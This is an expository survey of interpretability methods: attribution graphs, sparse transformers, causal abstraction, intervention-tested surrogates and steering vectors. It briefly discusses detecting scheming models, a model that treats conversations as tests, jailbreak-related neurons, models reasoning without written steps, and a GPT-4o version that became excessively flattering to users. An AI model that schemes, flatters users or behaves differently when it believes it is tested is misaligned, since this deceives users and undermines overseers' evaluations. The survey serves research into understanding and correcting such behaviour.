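The best-known result of this method comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin". It might have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

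The attribution graph showed two routes to the answer. In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features, a group that promotes naming a capital. The other route was more direct. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

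They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the original model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though these needed stronger interventions.

Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt also changes the answer to "Sacramento", and it doesn't require opening the model. But a model that had memorised a list of cities and capitals would respond to that change too, and it would have no intermediate "Texas" state to swap. The internal swap can distinguish the two models, which a surrogate fitted to their answers couldn't do, and it gives direct evidence that the intermediate step influences the answer.

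Lindsey and colleagues point out that some of their measurements are less informative than they look. Their procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so certain effects on earlier features are bound to agree with the graph. They put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento", which the procedure doesn't guarantee. Still, the swap was temporary and applied to one prompt. The researchers did not try to preserve the model's other uses of "Texas", so the experiment doesn't show that they could have changed this one without affecting the rest.

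Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet and found evidence of planning that would be harder to get from outside the model. The second line ended in "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed those features there and activated a feature for "green", the probability of the last word changed. The same intervention at any other position had no effect. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated.

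A surrogate that matches a model perfectly may reveal little about how the model works. For a model that adds two-digit numbers correctly, the simplest surrogate is *a + b*, which has 100% fidelity but doesn't show how Haiku computes 36 + 59. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku uses parallel pathways, including one that works out the final digit from the 6 and the 9 and others that estimate the size of the sum. Together, these pathways produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the estimate of size stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98.

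The researchers warn against reading much into numbers like that 8. It is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice, but by the same logic suppressing the 9 should give 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, and the model answered 91. The researchers could tell from their graph which pathway would break, but not exactly what the broken model would do. Someone planning a precise correction would need to predict both.

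### Models with fewer connections

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers took another route by training new transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. They hope these models will form circuits small enough to read without a transcoder.

The usual comparison is a circuit that researchers described in 2022, which lets a language model finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and the researchers did not try to explain the MLP layers. In the sparse transformers, about half a dozen attention channels and neurons account for behaviours of roughly similar complexity, and a person can often fully understand such a circuit in a day.

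The OpenAI team check a circuit by replacing the activation of every component outside it with that component's average value and seeing whether the model can still do the task. The result can depend on which text they average over. In the 2022 example, every test sentence mentions two people. A component that detects this would have a high average over those sentences, so the circuit could still rely on it even though the explanation leaves it out. The OpenAI team average over all the training text, which removes most of the information the circuit could get this way.

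Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. The sparse circuits have not met that standard. Neurons and connections picked at random from these models are also much harder to understand than those in the circuits the team isolated.

### Two arguments for understanding the whole model

Leo Gao, who worked on the sparse transformers, defends the aim of understanding neural networks completely. One of his arguments is that some hypotheses are hard to tell apart by watching a model's behaviour, such as whether it is scheming (behaving well while pursuing hidden aims). Gao compares behavioural research to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the combined results can mislead. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows the program's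 state as it runs, often discovers several wrong assumptions at once.

His other argument concerns future AI systems, which may be very different from today's. If developers know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on a new system, and they are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes a program by switching settings on and off until the error goes away.

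Both arguments support looking inside the model, but they may not require a complete account of it. A programmer can use a debugger without reading the whole program. Gao's case is strongest when researchers want to rule something out. They can detect scheming by finding only the part of the model that does it, but to show that a model isn't scheming, they need to know that nothing they have left unexplained could produce scheming.

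One critic replied that this standard is impossible to meet. Models learn more detail about the world than any human can hold in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model changes the answer, and backup pathways make that difficult in practice. The critic added that if Gao would accept answers that are merely more reliable than those from other methods, his programme looks much like the pragmatists'.

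Gao concedes that complete understanding may be impossible. He also reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones. He sees this as a reason for optimism, because researchers can reduce a shortfall that they can measure. The zero scores also mean that nobody has yet explained a trained language model to the standard he argues for.

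### Localisation, intervention and certification

Neel Somani proposes a more limited goal, borrowed from software engineering. Engineers can't prove that a web browser will never crash, but they can prove that a particular routine uses memory safely. Somani thinks an explanation of a neural network should support three comparable steps, all within a precisely specified set of inputs.

Localisation means identifying the mechanism responsible for a behaviour. Researchers can test the strongest localisation claims by searching the domain for counterexamples, such as an input on which the behaviour occurs while the mechanism is inactive. Intervention means changing the mechanism so that the behaviour disappears throughout the domain and nothing else in the domain changes. Certification means proving that the intervention has this effect on every input in the domain, not just a sample.

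All of this is easy for loan network 1, because the domain has two inputs, the unit h produces the refusals, and we can certify the edit by running both cases with h set to 0. In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues did part of this. They located groups of features and changed the answer as they had predicted, but they did so for only one prompt and certified nothing.

Some of a language model's tasks have few enough inputs to test them all. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. An engineer who altered the model's arithmetic could rerun these sums and know exactly what had changed. She would not need an explanation to certify the edit, even if she had found it by trial and error. An explanation becomes necessary when there are too many inputs to run. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10^94 prompts, and a claim about all of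 them would need a mathematical proof based on the model's structure.

Somani therefore ties his proposal to formal verification, the use of software to prove properties of programs. He regards the standard attention mechanism as the main obstacle and suggests redesigning it. He does not require a certified explanation to be the only correct one or to turn the network into a readable program, and he accepts that it will never show that a model cannot produce harmful output in general.

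Somani's standard is the closest in this section to what the lender wanted, because it covers both removing and preserving behaviour. It remains mostly a plan for large language models. The precedents he cites are small or isolated circuits and networks that researchers have simplified for the purpose.

### How much of the model the explanations cover

The main objection to this approach is its limited coverage. Researchers have explained particular behaviours on particular prompts, and critics doubt that these explanations add up to an understanding of the model.

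One reason for doubt is that error terms make an attribution graph exact on its prompt without explaining the part they fill in. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt's words, and the rest began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they could trace 37%. Errors can dominate the graph on unusual prompts of the kind that safety researchers most want to understand. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software with its letters scrambled, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

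Freezing attention leaves a different gap in the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended and offered three options, of which (B), 1945, was correct. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on the text after "(b)". It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer, because that depended on what the attention heads attended to, and the researchers describe graphs in such cases as "essentially useless".

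Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they write that even there they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the method fails on most prompts and each graph takes considerable time and skill to read, it can't be the routine way to check a model that answers millions of people.

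The sparse transformers avoid error terms, but they are new models that researchers trained to be readable, and they don't explain the opaque models that people already use. A hospital that wants to know why its existing system misjudges some patients learns nothing directly from a circuit in a different model. For language, sparse transformers are a step toward following Rudin's advice to build readable models from the start.

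### Replies to the coverage objection

Some researchers now question whether a replacement is needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and that people can understand most neurons as they are. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of neurons had one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable on the most generous measure used in an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started.

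If this is right, researchers can avoid the most awkward part of circuit tracing. They can study the model's own neurons without a transcoder, so they have no transcoder errors to fill in. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), likewise reports that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. It uses AI agents to write descriptions of neurons and tests how well the descriptions predict when a neuron will fire. These methods could reduce the human effort.

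Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on how strong an activation has to be to count and on what an auditor counts as one job. Independent work by Shone and Dunlap (2026) supports him on at least one question. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what neurons contribute to a model's output, not just what makes them fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seems to have two unrelated jobs because it is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John".

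A network with readable neurons can still be hard to correct. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could understand how the model recalled it and still have no single place to intervene.

A good description of a part may not show what the part does, either. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders, a relative of transcoders, can score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations even when their directions have barely moved from random starting values. The 90% figure is an estimate of how many neurons people can describe, so we can't tell from it alone how much of the model's computation they can explain.

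The connections between parts pose a further problem. An attribution graph applies to only one prompt, while reading the weights directly would in principle give an account that applies to every prompt. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that this is hard because, when many features share a limited number of dimensions, large weights can link features that never act together on real text. Someone reading the weights would mistake these links for working connections, although they are useless or even harmful to the model. The study uses a transformer with a single layer, which suggests that a complete reading of a commercial model is still far off.

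Researchers have also begun to address what frozen attention leaves unexplained. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) trains transcoders to replace both the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2, a small and old language model. One set reconstructs where each attention head attends, which was missing from the graph for the Second World War question. Gao suggests training a sparse transformer to match an existing model on a narrow range of text, so that its readable circuits would describe the model people use. Researchers would then need to check the match as they would for any other replacement.

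These replies weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. The evidence for individual findings, such as the "Texas" features, is good because it comes from interventions on the original model, but there is much weaker evidence that such findings will add up to a complete account. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient even for the important failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

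Two of the leading teams have changed their plans accordingly. Nanda, Engels and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) how their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026). Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts, but over the previous year its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

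Lindsey's reasons for the change are also reasons to keep looking inside models, and he does not say that full understanding is impossible. Anthropic needs to investigate cases in which its models have misbehaved, and these investigations often depend on knowing what the model was computing when it acted. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so reading a model's written reasoning may become less and less helpful.

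## The case for simplified models tested by intervention

Proponents of causal abstraction hold that a short, high-level description can guide internal interventions, provided researchers have fitted it to interventions or tested it on them. They therefore reject the choice between a simple explanation and one that can guide an internal edit. Supporters of surrogates mostly accept that a simple imitation cannot guide such an edit, and researchers who take models apart mostly accept that an account good enough to do so will be long and hard to produce.

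The loan networks make this plausible. The rule about flagged postcodes didn't help the engineer because it left out the unit h, not because it was short. For network 1, one more sentence would have let her predict the result of setting either unit to 0: *h determines the refusal and g determines the alarm.*

### When a network implements an algorithm

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) starts from the old philosophical question of what makes it true that a physical system, such as a brain, carries out a particular computation. An early answer required only a mapping under which the system's states follow one another as the computation's states do. Critics objected that, with a clever enough mapping, almost any system would count as performing almost any computation.

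Geiger and colleagues tighten the requirement by adding interventions. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, each consisting of variables and functions that compute one variable from others. A translation τ turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and a second translation ω turns an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

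τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i)

The equation holds when intervening on the network and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then intervening. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, the equation alone does not specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is located. A *constructive* abstraction does, because it assigns each variable its own group of units and ignores the units left over.

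The group can contain more than one unit. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network with four inputs and an algorithm in which one variable records whether the first two inputs are equal. The network represents this only through two units together. One unit holds x₁ − x₂ and the other holds x₂ − x₁, with negative values set to 0, so the two inputs are equal exactly when both units are 0.

### One interchange by hand

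Researchers usually test an abstraction with interchange interventions. They run the network on a *source* input and record an internal value, then run it on a *base* input with the recorded value inserted. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

Suppose a network adds three digits, and a researcher thinks it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. Her base input is (2, 3, 4), which sums to 9, and her source input is (6, 1, 1), which sums to 8.

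1. In the algorithm, S is 5 for the base and 7 for the source. With the 7 inserted into the base run, the algorithm gives 7 + 4 = 11.
2. In the network, she picks a unit h that she thinks holds S. She records its value on the source, inserts it into the base run and reads the output.
3. If the output is 11, the network has passed this test. The number is neither input's correct total, so the network could not have produced it by ignoring the swap or by repeating the source's answer.

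Network 4 computes h = a + b and outputs h + c. The swap gives 11, as she predicted. Network 5 computes h = b + c and outputs a + h. Its h is 2 on the source, so the swap gives 2 + 2 = 4. Both networks always add correctly, so the surrogate *a + b + c* has 100% fidelity to each. But over all pairs of inputs with digits from 0 to 9, her hypothesis has an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% for network 4 and 6.7% for network 5. Network 5 matches her prediction only when a − c happens to be the same in the base and the source.

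Real networks often spread a value over several units. Network 6 has two units, u = a + b + 2c and v = c, and outputs u − v. Neither unit holds a + b, and swapping u alone gives 9 − 4 = 5. But u − 2v always equals a + b, so the researcher can convert the pair (u, v) into (u − 2v, v), swap the first number and convert back. After the swap the pair is (7, 4), which converts back to u = 15 and v = 4, and the network outputs 11.

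This conversion is an alignment map, and it must be invertible so that the researcher can convert back to the network's own activations. Nobody can find the map by inspection in a large network, so researchers use distributed alignment search, which trains a map until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. They then measure accuracy on swaps held out from training.

An engineer could use such a map to edit the network. To make network 6 ignore a and b, she could set the converted value u − 2v to 0, leave v unchanged and convert back. The network would then output c. She would need to know only the three-line algorithm and where its intermediate sum is.

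### A proxy trained on counterfactuals

An alternative is to use interventions to build the simplified model from the start. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) tried an early version of this in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, on models that predict star ratings from restaurant reviews. They wanted to predict how a rating would change if one aspect of the visit, such as the service, had been different and the rest had stayed the same.

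Nobody can observe the review that a diner would have written after a different evening, so the CEBaB benchmark approximates it with edited reviews. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable so that only the food, service, noise or ambiance changed, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts.

The proxy is a second network that begins with the original's weights. Wu and colleagues train it on two objectives:

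Factual: proxy(review) ≈ original(review)

Counterfactual: proxy(review, with a signal that one concept has changed) ≈ original(rewritten review)

They tried two kinds of signal. The input version adds a special token to the review, such as one that means "the service is now bad". The hidden-state version reserves a block of the proxy's activations for each concept and uses an interchange, which replaces the service block with the one the proxy computes for another review that complains about the service. Since the swap is the only sign that anything has changed, training pushes the proxy to keep its information about service in that block.

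Wu and colleagues then tested how well each proxy predicted the change in the original model's output scores when a real rewritten review replaced the first one. For an original model based on BERT, a language model from 2018, the best earlier methods had an error of 0.74, measured as the distance between the predicted and actual changes. Both proxies had an error of 0.45. With cheaper training pairs, made by matching existing reviews that differed in only one aspect, the input version's error was 0.63. A simpler method, using GPT-3 to rewrite the review and running the original model on the result, was also competitive. For one older type of network, its error was 0.49, compared with 0.54 for the hidden-state proxy.

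These are good predictions of the effects of changing a review, which is an input intervention. Wu and colleagues never intervened inside the original model. They trained the proxy to have a service block, and the original may have no equivalent. An engineer who wanted to change how the original treats complaints about service would not learn from the proxy where to make the change.

She could deploy the proxy instead, as Wu and colleagues suggest. The hidden-state version rated reviews about as accurately as the original in all four architectures they tested, and it predicted its own responses to rewritten reviews better than it predicted the original's. This is like deploying a decision tree in place of a neural network, except that the proxy is still mostly opaque, with a few labelled places to intervene. The labels are imperfect. In one review, the word "delicious" affected the rating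 through the service block.

### Stating the questions first

The proxy did well on the questions it was trained to answer and was irrelevant to others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* builds a general framework on this point, scoring an explanation e by its average error L(e) over a mix of questions μ. It treats every explanation, including a circuit, as a surrogate. Researchers must declare the set E of explanations they are willing to consider, as well as μ and the measure of error. If the questions are equally likely interchange interventions and each wrong answer counts as an error of 1, interchange-intervention accuracy is exactly 1 − L(e). A decision tree's fidelity is the same quantity when the questions are ordinary inputs.

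The framework also defines identifiability exactly. A task is identifiable if one explanation in E has a lower L(e) than all the others, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. For network 4, "add a and b first" and "add b and c first" both have zero error on ordinary inputs, but their errors differ under interchanges on h.

A researcher with several perfect explanations might hope to single one out by asking fewer questions. This cannot work. Write Z(μ) for the set of explanations that answer every question in μ correctly. If μ′ contains all the questions in μ and some more, then

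Z(μ′) ⊆ Z(μ)

because an explanation that gets everything on the longer list right also gets everything on the shorter list right. Dropping questions can therefore leave the number of perfect explanations unchanged or increase it, but never reduce it. The result does not extend to imperfect explanations. If two of them tie with one mistake each, on different questions, deleting one of those questions produces a winner, but only by hiding its mistake.

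How researchers can honestly break a tie depends on its cause. If the network has several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, they need more varied interventions. If E contains too many flexible explanations, they need to narrow it. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the pathways. The framework also does not stop researchers from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation, although readers can see which questions they chose.

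### Python programs in place of attention heads

Two projects from 2026 bring simplified descriptions into contact with the original model's own parts, which the restaurant proxies never did. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, wrote Python programs to take over from attention heads. The researchers recorded each head's attention pattern, which is a weight for every pair of positions, on simple stories. They gave a summary to the language model Claude Sonnet 4 and asked for a program that would reproduce the pattern from the text alone. After one round of corrections, they scored each program by its overlap with the head:

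overlap = (sum of the smaller of the two weights at each pair of positions) / (sum of the larger)

An overlap of 1 means the patterns are identical. It cost about $150 to generate the whole library of programs for four models, which have 1,664 heads in total.

Hayes and colleagues then ran the models with programs supplying the attention weights, starting with the heads that had the best overlap. When they replaced a quarter of the heads, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16%. On six question-answering benchmarks, they could replace 30–40% of the heads without a significant loss.

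Those figures look less impressive beside a control in which the researchers deleted the same heads. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the programs did no better than deletion on perplexity until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. On the question-answering benchmarks, replacement and deletion gave almost the same results until about half the heads were affected in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. To that extent, the experiment shows that the models could do without those heads, and a wrong program might have passed too, provided it did no harm. Programs from the wrong category did do harm, raising perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. For GPT-2 and the larger Llama-3B, the right programs also beat deletion on perplexity at every level tested.

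In 95.8% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama, the best program for a head was one that Claude had written for a different head. Many heads follow a few common patterns, such as attending mostly to the first token, so a high overlap may be weak evidence that a program captures what is particular to a given head. The programs fit many other heads badly, with an overlap below 60%.

An engineer can read one of these programs and change a line of it, which is far easier than changing a head's weights. But the replacement test has two limits. A program reproduces only where a head attends, and the original weights still determine what information the head moves. A program also takes only the text as input, whereas a real head responds to the activations of earlier layers, so editing an earlier layer might shift the head's attention but would not change the program's. Hayes and colleagues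 tested their replacements on ordinary text, so we can't tell from their results whether the modified model would respond to further internal edits as the original does.

### Rules tied to neurons

The second project uses a surrogate to decide where to look inside the model. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, applied it to arithmetic and to jailbreaks in three open models with up to 7 billion parameters. For arithmetic, the method works like this:

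1. They fit if-then rules that separate the problems a model gets right from those it gets wrong. A condition might be that the result lies between 175 and 200.
2. They use a rule to divide the problems into two groups and ablate large sets of "neurons", by which they mean single numbers in the output of an MLP layer. If a set flips enough answers in either group, they halve it and test each half, and they continue until they reach single neurons. The threshold is about 20% of the answers.
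3. For each neuron they find, they fit a second rule that predicts *which* answers will flip when someone ablates that neuron.

The second rule is as simple as the loan rule, but it describes an internal intervention. An engineer can use it to predict what will happen if she switches off a particular part of the model.

Across both tasks and all three models, Sovrano and colleagues located 1,749 neurons and found rules for 399 of them that predicted the flips well on problems not used to fit the rules. For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, 114 of 135 neurons had such a rule, but for jailbreaks in GPT-J only 28 of 945 did.

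Searching by halving sets of neurons takes far fewer ablations than testing each neuron singly, but it misses some neurons. In the cases where the researchers could ablate every candidate singly, their search needed about 2% as many ablations. It found 97.0% of the neurons with the strongest effects but only 66.0% of all those above the threshold. To see whether the first set of rules had helped, they repeated the process with rules fitted to shuffled labels, and the number of good second rules fell from 399 to 124. When they divided the problems by clustering the model's activations, without a first set of rules, they got 342. The surrogate was useful for studying the model's interior, but only a little more useful than clustering, which needs no surrogate.

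In the most striking repair result, 72.8% of Qwen2-7B's arithmetic errors were corrected by at least one of the neuron ablations tested. No single ablation achieves that rate. Every originally correct answer also became wrong under at least one ablation, so an engineer would have to apply each ablation only to the problems it helps. Sovrano and colleagues point out that a rule can decide when to apply an ablation if the rule depends only on the prompt. They claim that their neurons are necessary for the behaviour under ablation, but not that they are sufficient for it or that no other set would work.

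### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The hybrids keep their descriptions close to the model's own components. Causal abstraction lets researchers search for an alignment map, and if the search is too free, the old objection about clever mappings applies again. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under conditions they consider reasonable, if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The two most important conditions are that each layer's activations preserve all the information in the input, and that for every possible output, some setting of each layer's activations would produce it.

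Roughly, the theorem holds because a sufficiently flexible map can compute the algorithm's answer itself. After a swap, the converted activations contain both the base input and the value from the source, which together determine that answer. The conversion back can then produce whatever activations make the network give that answer, so the network appears to follow the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find such maps. For a small untrained network with random weights, they reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of over 80% with an algorithm that checks whether pairs of inputs are equal. They then tried to align Pythia language models with an algorithm for completing sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink. The algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm perfectly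 with randomly initialised models of every size they tried.

A check proposed in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would expose this failure. Researchers run their whole method on the trained network and on several random copies of it, then compute

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which would count as evidence that the explanation reflects something the network learned. If every random copy scores 100%, p is 1, and even a perfect score for the trained network provides no such evidence.

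Even flexible maps did not always succeed. Accuracy stayed at around 50% for one algorithm, which copies its first input and then does the rest in one step. After further experiments, Sutter and colleagues suspected that their maps were not flexible enough for it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When the researchers tested a map on sentences containing names that had not appeared in its training, accuracy was low.

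### Restricting the maps

The obvious reply is to forbid such flexible maps. Most researchers already use linear ones, and the original form of distributed alignment search allows little more than rotations. The results from Pythia support this restriction. Flexible maps scored almost perfectly throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter model, even before it could do the task, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

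But a restriction to linear maps assumes that networks store the relevant variables along straight directions in their activations, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. The evidence for it is mixed. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite research on recurrent networks and on how language models add numbers as evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. If a variable is stored that way, a linear map will miss it, and the researcher may reject an algorithm that the network uses. This makes a low score ambiguous, but removing the restriction would make a high score ambiguous.

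Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case and use linear maps where they have reason to expect linear storage. They admit they cannot justify their intuition that the Pythia results favour linearity. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task.

Linear maps do not always show which algorithm a network uses either. Network 7 passes a, b and c along unchanged and adds all three in a single step, so it never computes an intermediate sum. A researcher can still rotate its activations so that one direction tracks a + b and another tracks b − a. Using the earlier base and source, she replaces the sum with 7 and keeps the difference at 1. Converting back gives a = 3 and b = 4, so the network outputs 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, matching the algorithm that adds a and b first. Doing the same with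 b + c gives an output of 4, matching the rival algorithm. Both hypotheses score 100% across all possible swaps.

Both results correctly predict what the network will output after an intervention, so an engineer who wants to control the total can rely on them. But neither is evidence that the network adds two of the numbers before adding the third.

The newest objection is more serious because it concerns maps that link features that are unconnected in the model. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add one neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's behaviour. A linear map can still make it look as if the model chooses the verb by the subject's gender.

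For example, suppose the gender neuron, which the model never uses, is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman". The number direction, which controls the verb, is −1 for both because both are singular, and would be positive for a plural. A researcher uses a map that tracks the sum of the two values and their difference (number minus gender). For "man" the sum is −4 and the difference is 2. For "woman" the sum is 2. She inserts the sum for "woman" into the run on "man" and keeps the difference at 2. Converting back gives a number value of 2, which is positive, so the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The swap has moved a signal from the unused gender neuron into the direction that controls the verb.

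Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates inputs by some property and another that steers the output, but neither has to influence the other in normal operation. Using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, they found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching the model under intervention is necessary for an explanation to be faithful, but not sufficient.

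In the imagined model, a further experiment, ablating the gender neuron by itself, would show that the neuron plays no part in choosing verbs, because every verb would stay the same. Directions in a trained model are rarely this inactive, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues concede that it is hard even to define what it means for two of them to operate independently. An engineer who trusted the map and tried to stop the model from choosing verbs by gender would be trying to remove a dependence that the map had created.

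## The case for correcting models without a full explanation

In 2025 a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the last stage of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit or an activation responsible for it. Potts defends interpretability research, but he admits that he can't point to a comparable safety success for it.

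Pragmatists think many corrections can work like this. They think an engineer needs something she can change and a reliable way to check whether the change worked. She doesn't need to imitate all of a model's behaviour or trace the mechanism behind a fault. If new instructions or more training aren't enough, she can change a direction in the model's activations.

### Making a steering vector

Suppose an engineer wants a model to stop treating its conversations as tests. She can make a steering vector as follows:

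1. She writes two sets of prompts. Those in set P tell the model that it is in a test, and those in set N tell it that it is talking to a real user.
2. She runs the model on every prompt x and records the activations h(x) at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. She averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other:

   v = (average of h(x) over P) − (average of h(x) over N)

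4. When the model runs on a new prompt, she adds a multiple of v to the activations at that layer:

   h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards treating the prompt as a test, and a negative α pushes it away. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two common versions of this method. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every token the model generates.

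For example, suppose a layer has two activations. The first is high when the model treats a prompt as a test, and the second rises with the length of the prompt. Two test prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 1), which average (4, 1). Two real-user prompts give (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average (1, 2). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, (3, −1). If a new prompt gives (7, 1), subtracting the vector once leaves (4, 2).

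The first number has fallen, as the engineer wanted, but the second has risen because her test prompts happened to be shorter. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) treats this as a central problem for steering. Sets of prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the intended concept, and the vector can encode any of these differences. Researchers can also compare a vector's effect with that of random vectors of the same length, as in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026). If the random vectors work equally well, the effect is not specific to the concept.

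The loan networks show how much steering depends on the inputs being contrasted. Only two inputs exist, so the engineer can only compare a flagged applicant with an unflagged one. In network 1, units h and g are both 1 for the flagged applicant and both 0 for the unflagged one. Subtracting the difference stops the refusals but also turns off the fraud alarm, and the same happens in networks 2 and 3. Steering removes the refusals from network 2, where setting h to 0 had failed, but it fails the preservation test in all three networks.

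### Starting from a concept

Steering is part of representation engineering, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) presented in *Representation Engineering* as a top-down alternative to studying circuits. Some neuroscientists explain thought through the connections between neurons, and others through patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues borrow this distinction and prefer the second approach, starting from a concept such as honesty.

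The basic method is to ask the model how much of the concept a text contains and record its activations just before it answers. The next step is to take the differences in activations between pairs of texts and find the direction along which those differences vary most. Typically, 5 to 128 examples are enough.

Zou and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three Llama 2 chat models averaged 32% under the standard scoring method, which takes the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. When the researchers instead took the answer that scored highest along a truthfulness direction, the average was between 57% and 61%, depending on the examples used to find the direction. The researchers infer that the models often had the right answer available internally when they gave a wrong one.

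Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this result is only a correlation. They also caution that a direction that is good for reading a concept may be poor for controlling it.

Besides adding or subtracting a vector, an engineer can project it out, which removes whatever part of the activations lies along it:

h′ = h − ((h · v) / |v|²) v

In the two-number example, projection takes (7, 1) to (1, 3). If a prompt already gives (1, 3), it has no component along v, so projection leaves it unchanged, whereas subtracting v would move it to (−2, 4). We can also compute a new vector for each input by running the model on that input under two contrasting instructions. Zou and colleagues found this much more effective than a fixed vector, but it requires extra computation every time the model runs.

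An engineer can do all of this without knowing how earlier layers produce the direction or how later layers use it.

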